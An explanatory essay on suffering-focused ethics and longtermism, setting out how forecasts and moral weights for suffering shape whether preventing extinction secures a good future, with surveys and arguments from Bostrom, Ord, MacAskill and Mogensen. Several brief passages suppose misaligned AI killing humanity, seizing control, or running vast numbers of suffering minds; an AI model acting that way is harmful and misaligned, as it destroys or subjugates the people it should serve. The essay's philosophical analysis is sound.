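# Suffering-focused ethics and why avoiding extinction does not guarantee a good future: how to represent the disagreement

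## The question and the positions that answer it

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special, though not always absolute, priority to reducing suffering. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, but it does not specify how to do so. A person can hold both. People who all care about the far future disagree about whether human survival is the main thing to secure, given that a surviving civilisation might contain suffering on a vast scale.

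The sentences "we must prevent extinction to secure a good future" and "survival may bring more suffering than it is worth" each combine a prediction about what will happen with a judgment about what matters, although they look like opposite answers to one question. Someone who writes the first is usually predicting that the centuries after a narrow escape from extinction would go well, and judging that their absence would be a loss even though nobody would be there to feel it. Taken literally, the sentence makes survival only a necessary condition of a good future, but readers tend to take it as a sufficient one. Someone who writes the second is predicting a good deal of suffering, and also judging how much happiness it would take to outweigh that suffering, which no forecast could settle. A critic who disputes only the forecast does not answer an author who was relying on that judgment.

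### Longtermism, expected value and the worth of extra lives

Ordinary long-range policy looks decades ahead, perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermists as taking seriously effects thousands or even millions of years away. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, reduce the view to two premises: that we can influence the long-term future, and that what happens then is very important. They object to writers who narrow it to the claim that humans must continue to exist. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering or protect animals can accept both premises. "Extinction-centred longtermism" is a convenient label for longtermism that puts preventing human extinction first, though few people who hold this view use the phrase.

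Most of the arguments rely on the expected value of an action, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected numbers of lives are calculated the same way. Thornley's *Summary* of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives an example. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. Ten million centuries would hold 10^17 lives, so the expected number is 10^14, or a hundred trillion. Allowing for settlement in space and for digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill put the lowest reasonable estimate at 10^24. These figures don't measure how good the lives would be. The future holds either enormous expected value or equally large expected harm, depending on whether the average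 life is good or bad.

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, happiness minus suffering, across everyone who ever lives. On this view, adding a happy person makes the outcome better in the same way as improving an existing person's life. Whether this is right is the central question of population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how to value the existence of additional people. Many philosophers disagree with total utilitarians. On person-affecting views, an act is good or bad only through its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. People who hold these views care, in Thornley's phrase, "about making lives good but not about making good lives". They think extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does not harm the people who then never come into existence.

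Person-affecting views also face a well-known difficulty, the non-identity problem, which is described in *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the effective altruism movement's website. A government's policies change who takes which job, and so who meets whom and who is born. A policy that left people badly off two centuries from now might therefore harm none of them, because they would not have existed without it. Many readers find that conclusion harder to accept than the totalist one.

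Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, puts the totalist picture into one formula:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

The sum runs over all future periods t. P(t) is the probability that civilisation reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the average moral value of their lives during that period. Sittler multiplies the averages as if population and quality of life varied independently, but admits that they may well not, since advanced technology could raise both. The formula still helps separate three things that writers on the subject often merge.

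### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an irreversibly bad or stunted future. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms, which are a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. In Sittler's terms, "existential risk" therefore covers low values of P, low or negative values of Q, and values of N that stay small because humanity never spreads. For that reason, Sittler avoids the phrase and writes of extinction risk when he means extinction.

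"Extinction" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the end of humanity or the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. In March 2025, the EA Forum held a public debate, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, on whether preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive deserves extra effort. One contributor warned that human extinction does not entail total extinction. If AI systems killed every human and built a lasting civilisation of their own, humanity would be extinct but intelligent life from Earth would not. People who voted on the debate statement with different meanings in mind were answering different questions.

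An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. This definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group mainly concerned with such risks. "Significant" means significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future and could do something about, so somebody who expects a great deal of suffering will set a higher threshold.

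Some examples show how the terms differ. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause extinction, which is an existential catastrophe. The deaths would be dreadful, but this is not an s-risk, because the human suffering would be limited to the present population, which is tiny compared with the numbers in the previous section's estimates. A totalitarian world government that could never fall, ruling a population of today's size on Earth alone, would be an existential catastrophe in which humanity survives. If that government settled other stars and kept most of its subjects in misery, its rule would be both an existential catastrophe and a realised s-risk. Human extinction can also coincide with vast suffering. A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might kill all humans and then run great numbers of suffering minds because their work was useful to it.

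An s-risk can also occur without an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. If each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, the event reduces the future's total value by only one part in ten billion, and a total utilitarian will still judge that future very good. Only someone who weighs suffering more than ten billion times as heavily as happiness, or who holds a lexical view, on which some suffering cannot be outweighed by any amount of happiness, would judge it bad on balance. But the total utilitarian still has strong reason to prevent the event, because 10^25 miserable lives would be a far greater loss than any in human history.

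### Moral and factual disagreement

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the moral part of such judgements, which is how much happiness can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. We can express this as a suffering weight, w, the number of units of happiness needed to counterbalance one unit of suffering. On the symmetric view, w = 1. If a surviving civilisation would contain H units of happiness and S units of suffering in expectation, its value is H − wS, which is positive only when H/S is greater than w.

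People can disagree about the ratio, which is a forecast, or about the weight, which is a moral judgement. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. They disagree only about the weight: Ana sets w at 1 and welcomes survival, while Ben sets it at 100 and does not. Now suppose Carla shares Ben's weight of 100 but expects a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering. She welcomes survival, and she disagrees with Ben only about the forecast. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that notable effective altruists gave the million-to-one estimate in private communication. Its own essay calls that figure far too high but does not simply predict a miserable future. It grants that the expected ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit above it, if one treats extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equal in importance.

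Sittler uses "future-optimism" for the belief that the average Q will be positive in the periods that matter and "future-pessimism" for the belief that most of the future will be bad. A future-pessimist can have perfectly symmetric values, and someone with strongly suffering-focused values can still expect most future lives to be happy. If an author uses "pessimist" without explaining it, readers can't tell whether it refers to expectations about the future or to suffering-focused values.

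Facts and values are harder to separate in practice than the formula suggests. Any ratio of happiness to suffering depends on comparing their intensities, which the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes involves subjective judgement. Deciding who counts involves both the scientific question of whether fish can suffer and the moral question of whether their suffering should weigh as much as ours. Horta and Rozas argue that a future that looks good when only humans are counted could look very different once every sentient being is included. Population ethics also affects the result, because someone who sees no value in creating happy people will leave much of H out of the calculation, whatever the forecast.

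### Four positions

The table lists the main answers to the question of what to put first. The answers are simplified, and authors often fit more than one row.

| Position | How survival might turn out | How much suffering counts | Why this comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction first | Probably good on balance | Often about as much as happiness | Extinction is permanent and forfeits all later value |
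| Improve the futures in which we survive | Probably good, but far short of the best possible | No special weight needed | Most of the attainable value lies in quality, and few people work on it |
| Prevent vast suffering because suffering has moral priority | Possibly very bad for great numbers, even if good for most | More than happiness, for some holders without limit | Extra happiness does not readily make up for suffering |
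| Prevent vast suffering on factual or neglectedness grounds | Either bad on balance, or good with a neglected risk of terrible outcomes | Possibly the same as happiness | The danger is larger than people assume, or easier to reduce |

The core of the case for improving the futures in which we survive is simple arithmetic. The *Supplement* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, approximates the value of the future as "Surviving" multiplied by "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates this with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future then worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would gain 2% of the best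 feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

That factor of 36 compares completely solving one problem with completely solving the other, and nobody can do either. A donor or researcher needs to know the gain per unit of effort, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that we may be unable to improve flourishing at all. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. His term "Surviving" includes avoiding the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as avoiding extinction.

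The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay contains both positions that prioritize preventing vast suffering. It recommends that people with suffering-focused values address s-risks before extinction risks. It also appeals to readers for whom suffering is one strong concern among several, arguing that hardly anyone works on these risks and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving the best. A total utilitarian could be persuaded by the point about neglect without changing any moral belief, so it is a mistake to infer an author's ethics from their work on s-risks.

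Holders of all four positions agree that avoiding extinction does not guarantee a good future. Ord, whose book argues for protecting humanity from extinction and other existential catastrophes, includes permanent dystopia among the dangers. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity survives but its future falls 90% short of the best. According to Thornley, Greaves and MacAskill accept that anyone who expects long-term survival to be bad on balance might consider near-term extinction the lesser evil, and they add that reducing the number of bad future lives matters on every plausible moral view. A text that presents this point as unique to suffering-focused ethics misdescribes the opponents of that view and leaves out what suffering-focused authors distinctively believe.

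The positions differ partly over how bad survival could be. Ord describes the unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", which puts it near zero, about level with extinction. If no surviving future were worse than that, preventing extinction could gain a great deal and lose nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers futures far below zero. It compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, some of which contain suffering on an unprecedented scale, and notes that the lottery looks less attractive the more one cares about suffering relative to happiness. MacAskill's series mostly sets such futures aside, though he says that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how much one thinks can be done about them.

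People who agree on the forecast and on how much weight to give suffering can still disagree about what to do first. One contributor to the EA Forum debate thought the whole question was of little use, because few interventions predictably affect either the chance of extinction or the quality of the future without also affecting the other. This seems partly right, since work that makes the world more stable plausibly helps with both. But the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a possible exception. Disaster shelters could make humanity more likely to survive a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild a society with worse values and fiercer arms races than the one it replaced.

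## Stating the case for preventing extinction first

The modern case for putting extinction first begins with *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much greater than the step from peace to 99%, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and the Earth might stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to think the step from peace to 99% was greater, as it is if only deaths are counted. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% takes 7.92 billion lives, and killing everyone takes another 80 million.

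### How the numbers become astronomical

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives a lost future would contain. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to have about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Computers built around the stars could hold many more. Bostrom cites an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for each star and assumes that simulating a human brain takes 10^17, which gives 10^38 simulated lives every century. Even on the biological estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

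Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care more about whether space settlement ever happens than about how soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least that length. He concludes that, for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

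His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), makes the point with a much smaller future. Suppose that humanity never leaves Earth, that the planet supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that each person lives for about a century. That gives 10^16 lives. Now suppose someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

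10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The expected gain is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability too small for anyone to notice.

In his doctoral dissertation of the same year, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead counts years instead of lives. He estimates that civilisation's expected future is ten billion more years. *The Long-Term Future* shows one way to reach that figure, by multiplying a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years by a 1% chance of then settling space, and by the 100 trillion years that a spacefaring civilisation might last. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years. Ending all war might make the present century twice as good, the equivalent of about one extra century, so the small cut in risk would be a hundred times better.

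### The premises behind the sum

Like the population estimates in the previous section, these calculations show only how large the future might be, not whether it would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes claims about the size of the future's expected value from claims about whether that value is positive or negative.

The claim about sign depends on a moral premise, that adding a good life makes the world better, and a mostly factual one, that future lives will be good on average. Bostrom states the factual premise openly in 2003. He calls it a weak assumption because most people suppose that typical lives today are worth living, and because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. But the second reason concerns only what such a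 civilisation could do, and it might have the means to make every life good yet use them for something else.

Greaves and MacAskill also state the premise, assuming lives of "significantly positive welfare" before calculating that the same tiny cut in risk would be worth a million lives on their restricted estimate of 10^14 people. According to *Axiological Cluelessness*, the premise is only implicit in Beckstead's count of years and Bostrom's 2013 count of lives. The preprint says a defender of the premise could point out that people live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of infectious disease, and many societies have extended moral concern to groups they once excluded. It then questions whether trends covering a few centuries can support a forecast for a billion years. Like Horta and Rozas, it also notes that the usual calculations count only humans.

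The estimate that a cut in risk is worth 10^8 lives also assumes that the cut raises the chance of getting all 10^16. Reducing this century's risk may not do that, because humanity could still die out in a later century. Sittler, drawing on unpublished work by Ord, models this. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, the expected future of civilisation is another 99 centuries. If it is 50%, the expected future is only one century. Halving the risk in the present century alone adds half a century in both cases, because a lower risk means a longer future to save but less risk to remove.

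Half a century of extra civilisation is valuable, though hardly astronomical. To get a much larger figure, the defender has to expect that risk will fall later, or that we can do something now that lowers it in many centuries at once. Sittler gives an example in which the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% after that. Halving this century's risk then adds 19.5 centuries, and the gain grows as the later risk shrinks. Risk might fall because humanity had already invented, and survived, every dangerous technology, or because people lived around so many distant stars that no single disaster could reach them all. Two total utilitarians could disagree about whether either will happen, since that is an empirical question.

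The argument does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom says it also works for people who value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that one person's good does not count for less because many others are doing well, and that the future counts as much as the present. He thinks the conclusion still holds if either condition is moderately relaxed. Ord's *The Precipice* adds reasons that don't depend on counting future lives, such as what we owe to the generations who handed civilisation down to us.

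### Maxipok

Bostrom summarised the practical conclusion in a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This requires more than human survival, since a permanent global tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. The rule is not a complete morality, because it leaves aside what people owe to their families or to those they have promised to help.

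Maxipok ignores differences between acceptable outcomes, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) objects to it on this ground. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival without the world government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

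Bostrom recognized this difficulty and wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they do, moving from a very bad future to a very good one matters far more than any difference within either group. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption of this fairly sharp split Dichotomy, and the dispute over maxipok is largely about whether it holds.

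One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Another is that value has a ceiling which a decent future would easily approach. Such a future might have a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, at peace and with nature restored. Hardly anyone would trade it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still, which suggests that it already has a good share of all attainable value. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects both defences. Against the first, it describes an immortal dictator who holds all power. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it, and the society could then settle almost anywhere between terrible and excellent. This seems a fair reply to the claim that improvement is inevitable, but a weaker one to the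 claim that it is likely, which MacAskill's *Better Futures* series discusses at greater length.

### The objection from neutrality

People who hold the person-affecting views described earlier reject the moral premise. In the best-known statement of their position, Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should be in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the case for preventing extinction has to rest on how extinction would affect the people alive at the time.

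Bostrom calculated that, counting only people alive at the time, sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, or 240 billion years of life in all. He puts this loss in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would have to compete with other good causes.

He adds that extinction might again be astronomically bad even in the view of someone who is neutral about creating people. Suppose there is at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will benefit from technology that stops ageing, and will live to enjoy the resources of other stars. Extinction would take that from them. But that person also has reason to want the technology soon, because people alive now will die of old age while they wait. Someone with Narveson's view therefore has to balance safety against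 speed, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

The usual reply to neutrality is that it is hard to state consistently. The philosopher John Broome compares three outcomes: a possible person never exists, she exists and has a fairly good life, or she exists and has an excellent life. If adding her is neutral, and neutral means "equally good", then both outcomes in which she exists are exactly as good as the one in which she does not, and therefore as good as each other. But the excellent life is plainly better for her and worse for nobody.

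A defender can answer that "neutral" means "not comparable", so that adding her is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. This removes the contradiction, but if adding people can't be ranked against not adding them, then a policy that harms existing people and also creates new ones may be impossible to rank as well, even when the harm is real. The non-identity problem, described in the previous section, is another difficulty for the view. Neither difficulty proves that creating happy people is good, and philosophers who find Narveson's slogan compelling often prefer to accept them.

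*The Long-Term Future* offers a weaker reply, that most people would rather spare a hundred people from suffering a century from now than one person from the same suffering next year. This suggests that people care about future generations, but not that they think it good to bring those generations into existence, which is what Narveson denied. Some suffering-focused writers accept that creating happy lives is neutral but hold that creating miserable ones is bad, so in their view survival can add harm without adding good.

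### What people outside philosophy think

Surveys can test Parfit's guess about how most people would react. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. People who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying was larger or smaller than the gap between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second gap as larger as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

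Schubert and colleagues put this to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, each of whom saw one of five versions. The control version gave only the outcomes. Another replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. In the "salience" version, the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the "utopia" version, if humanity survives, it lives on for a very long time in a future better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students, and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

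The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had given the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

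Parfit was right about most people, at least in their first reactions. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that this is partly because people focus on the victims when a catastrophe kills humans. The sterilisation evidence is weaker, since the difference from the control version narrowly missed statistical significance in the American sample. Reminding people about the long term roughly doubled the control figure in both countries, and describing a wonderful future raised it much further.

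The comparison between the salience and utopia versions matters most here, because both draw attention to the long term but only the utopia version promises that it will be good. In Britain the share rose from 50% with the salience version to 77% with the utopia version. Part of that rise might come from the wording, since the utopia version also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. But in an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team, people who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, respondents expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Their average answer to whether a new happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to Narveson's neutrality.

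None of the five versions described a long and miserable future, so the results can't show how far such a description would shift people's judgments. The percentages also leave out anyone who gave a different ranking, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students in the control group. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might lead people towards Parfit's answer, because those who did better on a test of reflective thinking chose it more often. But this is a correlation, and even if careful thought did have that effect, Parfit's answer could still be wrong.

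The American and Oxford samples were the team's own replications. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, compared with 78% in the 2019 survey. They did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%, and Caviola worked on both papers, so the main result still seems to lack an independent test.

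Coleman and colleagues found that when Americans considered extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A separate American sample ranked it against seven other issues and put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it should come first. Bostrom's argument would put prevention first even if the chance were a tiny fraction of 30%. A short course in expected-value reasoning did not change how people ranked reducing extinction risk.

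### Mistakes in describing the view

Writers often use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction, though Bostrom's 2003 definition, like Ord's, also covers outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists flawed realisation as a separate class, in which humanity develops all the technology it could want but uses it to build something irreparably bad or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is for existential catastrophe, so a writer who reports it as the chance of extinction overstates what he said.

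The phrase "astronomical waste" causes similar trouble. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that writers commonly use it for the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom's paper used it for the value lost through delayed technological development. The paper's argument about safety is the relevant one to cite for the loss from extinction.

A more serious mistake is to say that people who put extinction first believe survival is enough. Bostrom and Ord both count permanent dystopia among the outcomes to prevent. Beckstead discusses "trajectory changes", which alter how well the future goes without necessarily affecting whether anyone survives, and he does not firmly rank reducing existential risk above them. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill also consider choices among futures in which humanity survives. A critic of these authors has to argue that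 future lives would not be good on average, or that good lives cannot make up for bad ones.

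## Stating the suffering-focused view

The claim that good lives cannot make up for bad ones has stronger and weaker versions, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord sorts the versions by how much more suffering counts than happiness. Suppose we could create a billion happy lives, free of all suffering, only if we also created one life of extreme torment. The versions differ on whether that would be better than creating nobody.

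### From extra weight to no weight for happiness

People at the weak end count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. They value an outcome at H − wS, the formula from the first section, with w above 1. Suppose the tormented life contains a thousand times as much suffering as each happy life contains happiness. If the unit is the happiness in one happy life, H is 10^9 and S is 1,000, so creating all these people is good as long as w is below a million. Someone who sets w at 100 would approve by a wide margin.

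The weight need not be constant. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Magnus Vinding holds that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one. This suggests that w increases with the intensity of the suffering.

Lexical views take their name from dictionary order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones tie. People who hold a lexical threshold view think that happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who says this of Auschwitz. If the torment in the test case passes the threshold, people who hold this view would refuse to create the billion happy lives, or even a trillion. Strict lexical negative utilitarians give avoiding the slightest pain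 priority over any amount of happiness, so happiness matters only when the suffering is equal. Absolute negative utilitarians value happiness only as a means of reducing suffering.

Several other theories resemble absolute negative utilitarianism in counting only problems. In Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism (1998), the problem is frustrated preferences, so satisfying a wish is no better than never having had it. In Lukas Gloor's tranquilism (2017), the problem is craving for one's experience to be different, so untroubled contentment is as good as bliss. Teo Ajantaival calls such theories "minimalist axiologies" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others). All of them treat the tormented life as bad and recognize no positive good in the billion painless lives that could outweigh it. They might even treat the painless lives as bad, if the people living them had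 unfulfilled wishes or cravings.

The table adds two easier cases, in which the billion happy people exist without the tormented life. In one, nobody suffers, and in the other, somebody gets a pinprick.

| View | How to value an outcome | No suffering | One pinprick | One life of extreme torment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | H − wS, with w above 1 | Good | Good | Good unless w is enormous |
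| Lexical threshold | Beyond some point, no H can outweigh S | Good | Good | Bad |
| Strict lexical | Compare S first and use H to break ties | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Absolute, or only problems count | −S, or minus the sum of all problems | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Real happy lives include some suffering, such as headaches and disappointments. A strict lexical or absolute negative utilitarian would therefore object to creating a billion of them even without the one tormented life, leaving aside any good they might do for others.

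Negative utilitarians combine one of these rankings with the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Others who give suffering priority accept a ranking but also think that people have rights, or duties that outcomes do not override, and some need no ranking at all. In *Compassionate Purpose* and the essays he has published alongside it, Vinding answers a 2025 argument that we are clueless about whether anything we do reduces suffering in the long run. He imagines a general who can halt his soldiers' torture of prisoners but can't tell what the distant consequences would be. Vinding argues that a compassionate person would stop the torture anyway, so concern for suffering can rest on what a virtuous person would do when the long-run consequences can't be predicted. This is a good reason to stop the torture, but it gives much less guidance to someone choosing among projects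 whose purpose is to change the distant future.

Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of those who had supported it or something close to it. For instance, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist described themselves in 1995 as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and Clark Wolf defended a principle of minimising suffering and deprivation for decisions about population. Knutsson grants that Ord may be closer to the truth about the absolute version, which is what philosophers usually mean by "negative utilitarianism". Ord does not object to classical utilitarians who weigh happiness and suffering equally but find that relieving suffering is usually the more effective way to help.

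### Why suffering might come first

The modern argument usually starts from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar appeal to make a contented man happier. Ord reads this as only a rule of thumb for public policy. Vinding disputes that reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, noting that Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty and listed it among the most important principles of humanitarian ethics. Vinding seems right, since nothing in the passage limits the appeal to governments. Both agree that Popper was not a utilitarian.

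Ord's better point is that Popper's example changes two things at once, because the person in pain is both suffering and worse off than the contented man. To separate the two, Ord asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses to help the wretched person may care mainly about the worst off, which is a different and more widely held view called prioritarianism. The test counts against giving every pain priority over every pleasure, but it has little force against giving priority only to extreme suffering, because the fortunate person's pain is minor.

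Urgency is also a claim about what to do first. A doctor can treat the patient in agony first without believing that no amount of health in other people could matter as much. Popper's appeal for help therefore supports working on suffering now, but it only partly supports refusing a billion happy lives because of one terrible one.

The second argument goes further by considering who suffers and who benefits. If I have a painful operation to improve my health, I receive the benefit, but in the test case the tormented person gets nothing from the happiness of the billion. Popper denied that one man's pleasure could outweigh another man's pain. The political philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld supports a similar view with a case from William James, in which millions live in bliss on condition that one lost soul suffers. Ursula Le Guin turned James's idea into a story about Omelas, a joyful city whose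 prosperity depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Most citizens accept the bargain once they learn of it, but a few leave the city.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that our sympathy for those who leave has much to do with weighing happiness against suffering. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong, and we can think it wrong to use a child this way regardless of how much happiness or suffering results. To test this, Mogensen imagines that the child is in a distant country and that the city's joy no longer depends on her misery, though rescuing her would still destroy that joy. In this case, he no longer feels that leaving her there is unjustified. Mayerfeld reports that he still has his intuition after a similar change, so the case does little to resolve their disagreement.

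The argument from compensation also rules out more than some of its users want. Relieving a billion headaches would not compensate the tormented person either. Someone who rejects all trade-offs between people can't let the sum of many people's small pains outweigh one person's agony, as a negative utilitarian who minimises total suffering must. The argument fits better with a view that compares individuals one at a time and gives priority to whoever is worst off.

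The third argument starts from many people's intuition that we have strong reason not to create a child who would live in agony, but no comparable reason to create one who would be happy. The miserable child would have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never created misses nothing. Anyone who accepts both judgments should reject the test case, because the billion happy lives add nothing in its favor and the tormented life counts against it. Unlike absolute negative utilitarianism, this view still gives happiness its full value in lives that exist anyway.

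Broome's problem with neutrality, described in the previous section, applies to the half of this asymmetry that concerns happy lives. Ord adds that such intuitions may be about creating people, not about suffering, and that views which deny value to new lives can accommodate them without giving suffering extra weight. That is correct, but those views and suffering-focused views often imply the same answer about whether a vast future population would be good.

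### A lexical conclusion from milder premises

In a July 2024 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen offers an argument for the lexical threshold view that doesn't require readers to find the view intuitive already. He does not endorse the conclusion, but is interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it.

Mogensen starts with two claims about whole lives. The first is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The usual alternative is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. The second is that, for any group of happy lives, enough lives not worth living would outweigh it. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least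 as good as C), and that people whose lives are the same in both populations don't affect it.

Applied to the test case, the argument runs as follows.

1. By the second claim, there is some number n of slightly bad lives such that creating them along with the billion happy lives would be worse than creating nobody.
2. By the first claim, there is some number m of tortured lives that is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
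3. A single tortured life must then be worse than any number of slightly bad ones too. If it were no worse than k of them, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k of them, which contradicts step 2.
4. Now replace the n slightly bad lives in step 1 with one tortured life. By step 3, this makes the outcome worse still.
5. So creating the billion happy lives and the one tortured life is worse than creating nobody. The reasoning would be the same for any number of happy lives.

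Mogensen thinks we gain little by disputing the assumptions about ranking. If some populations can't be ranked against each other, step 3 fails, but m tortured lives still outweigh any amount of happiness. Even if m were ten billion, it would be small compared with the expected future population, which one estimate puts at 10^28. If people unaffected by a choice can alter the ranking, then whether we should have children might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

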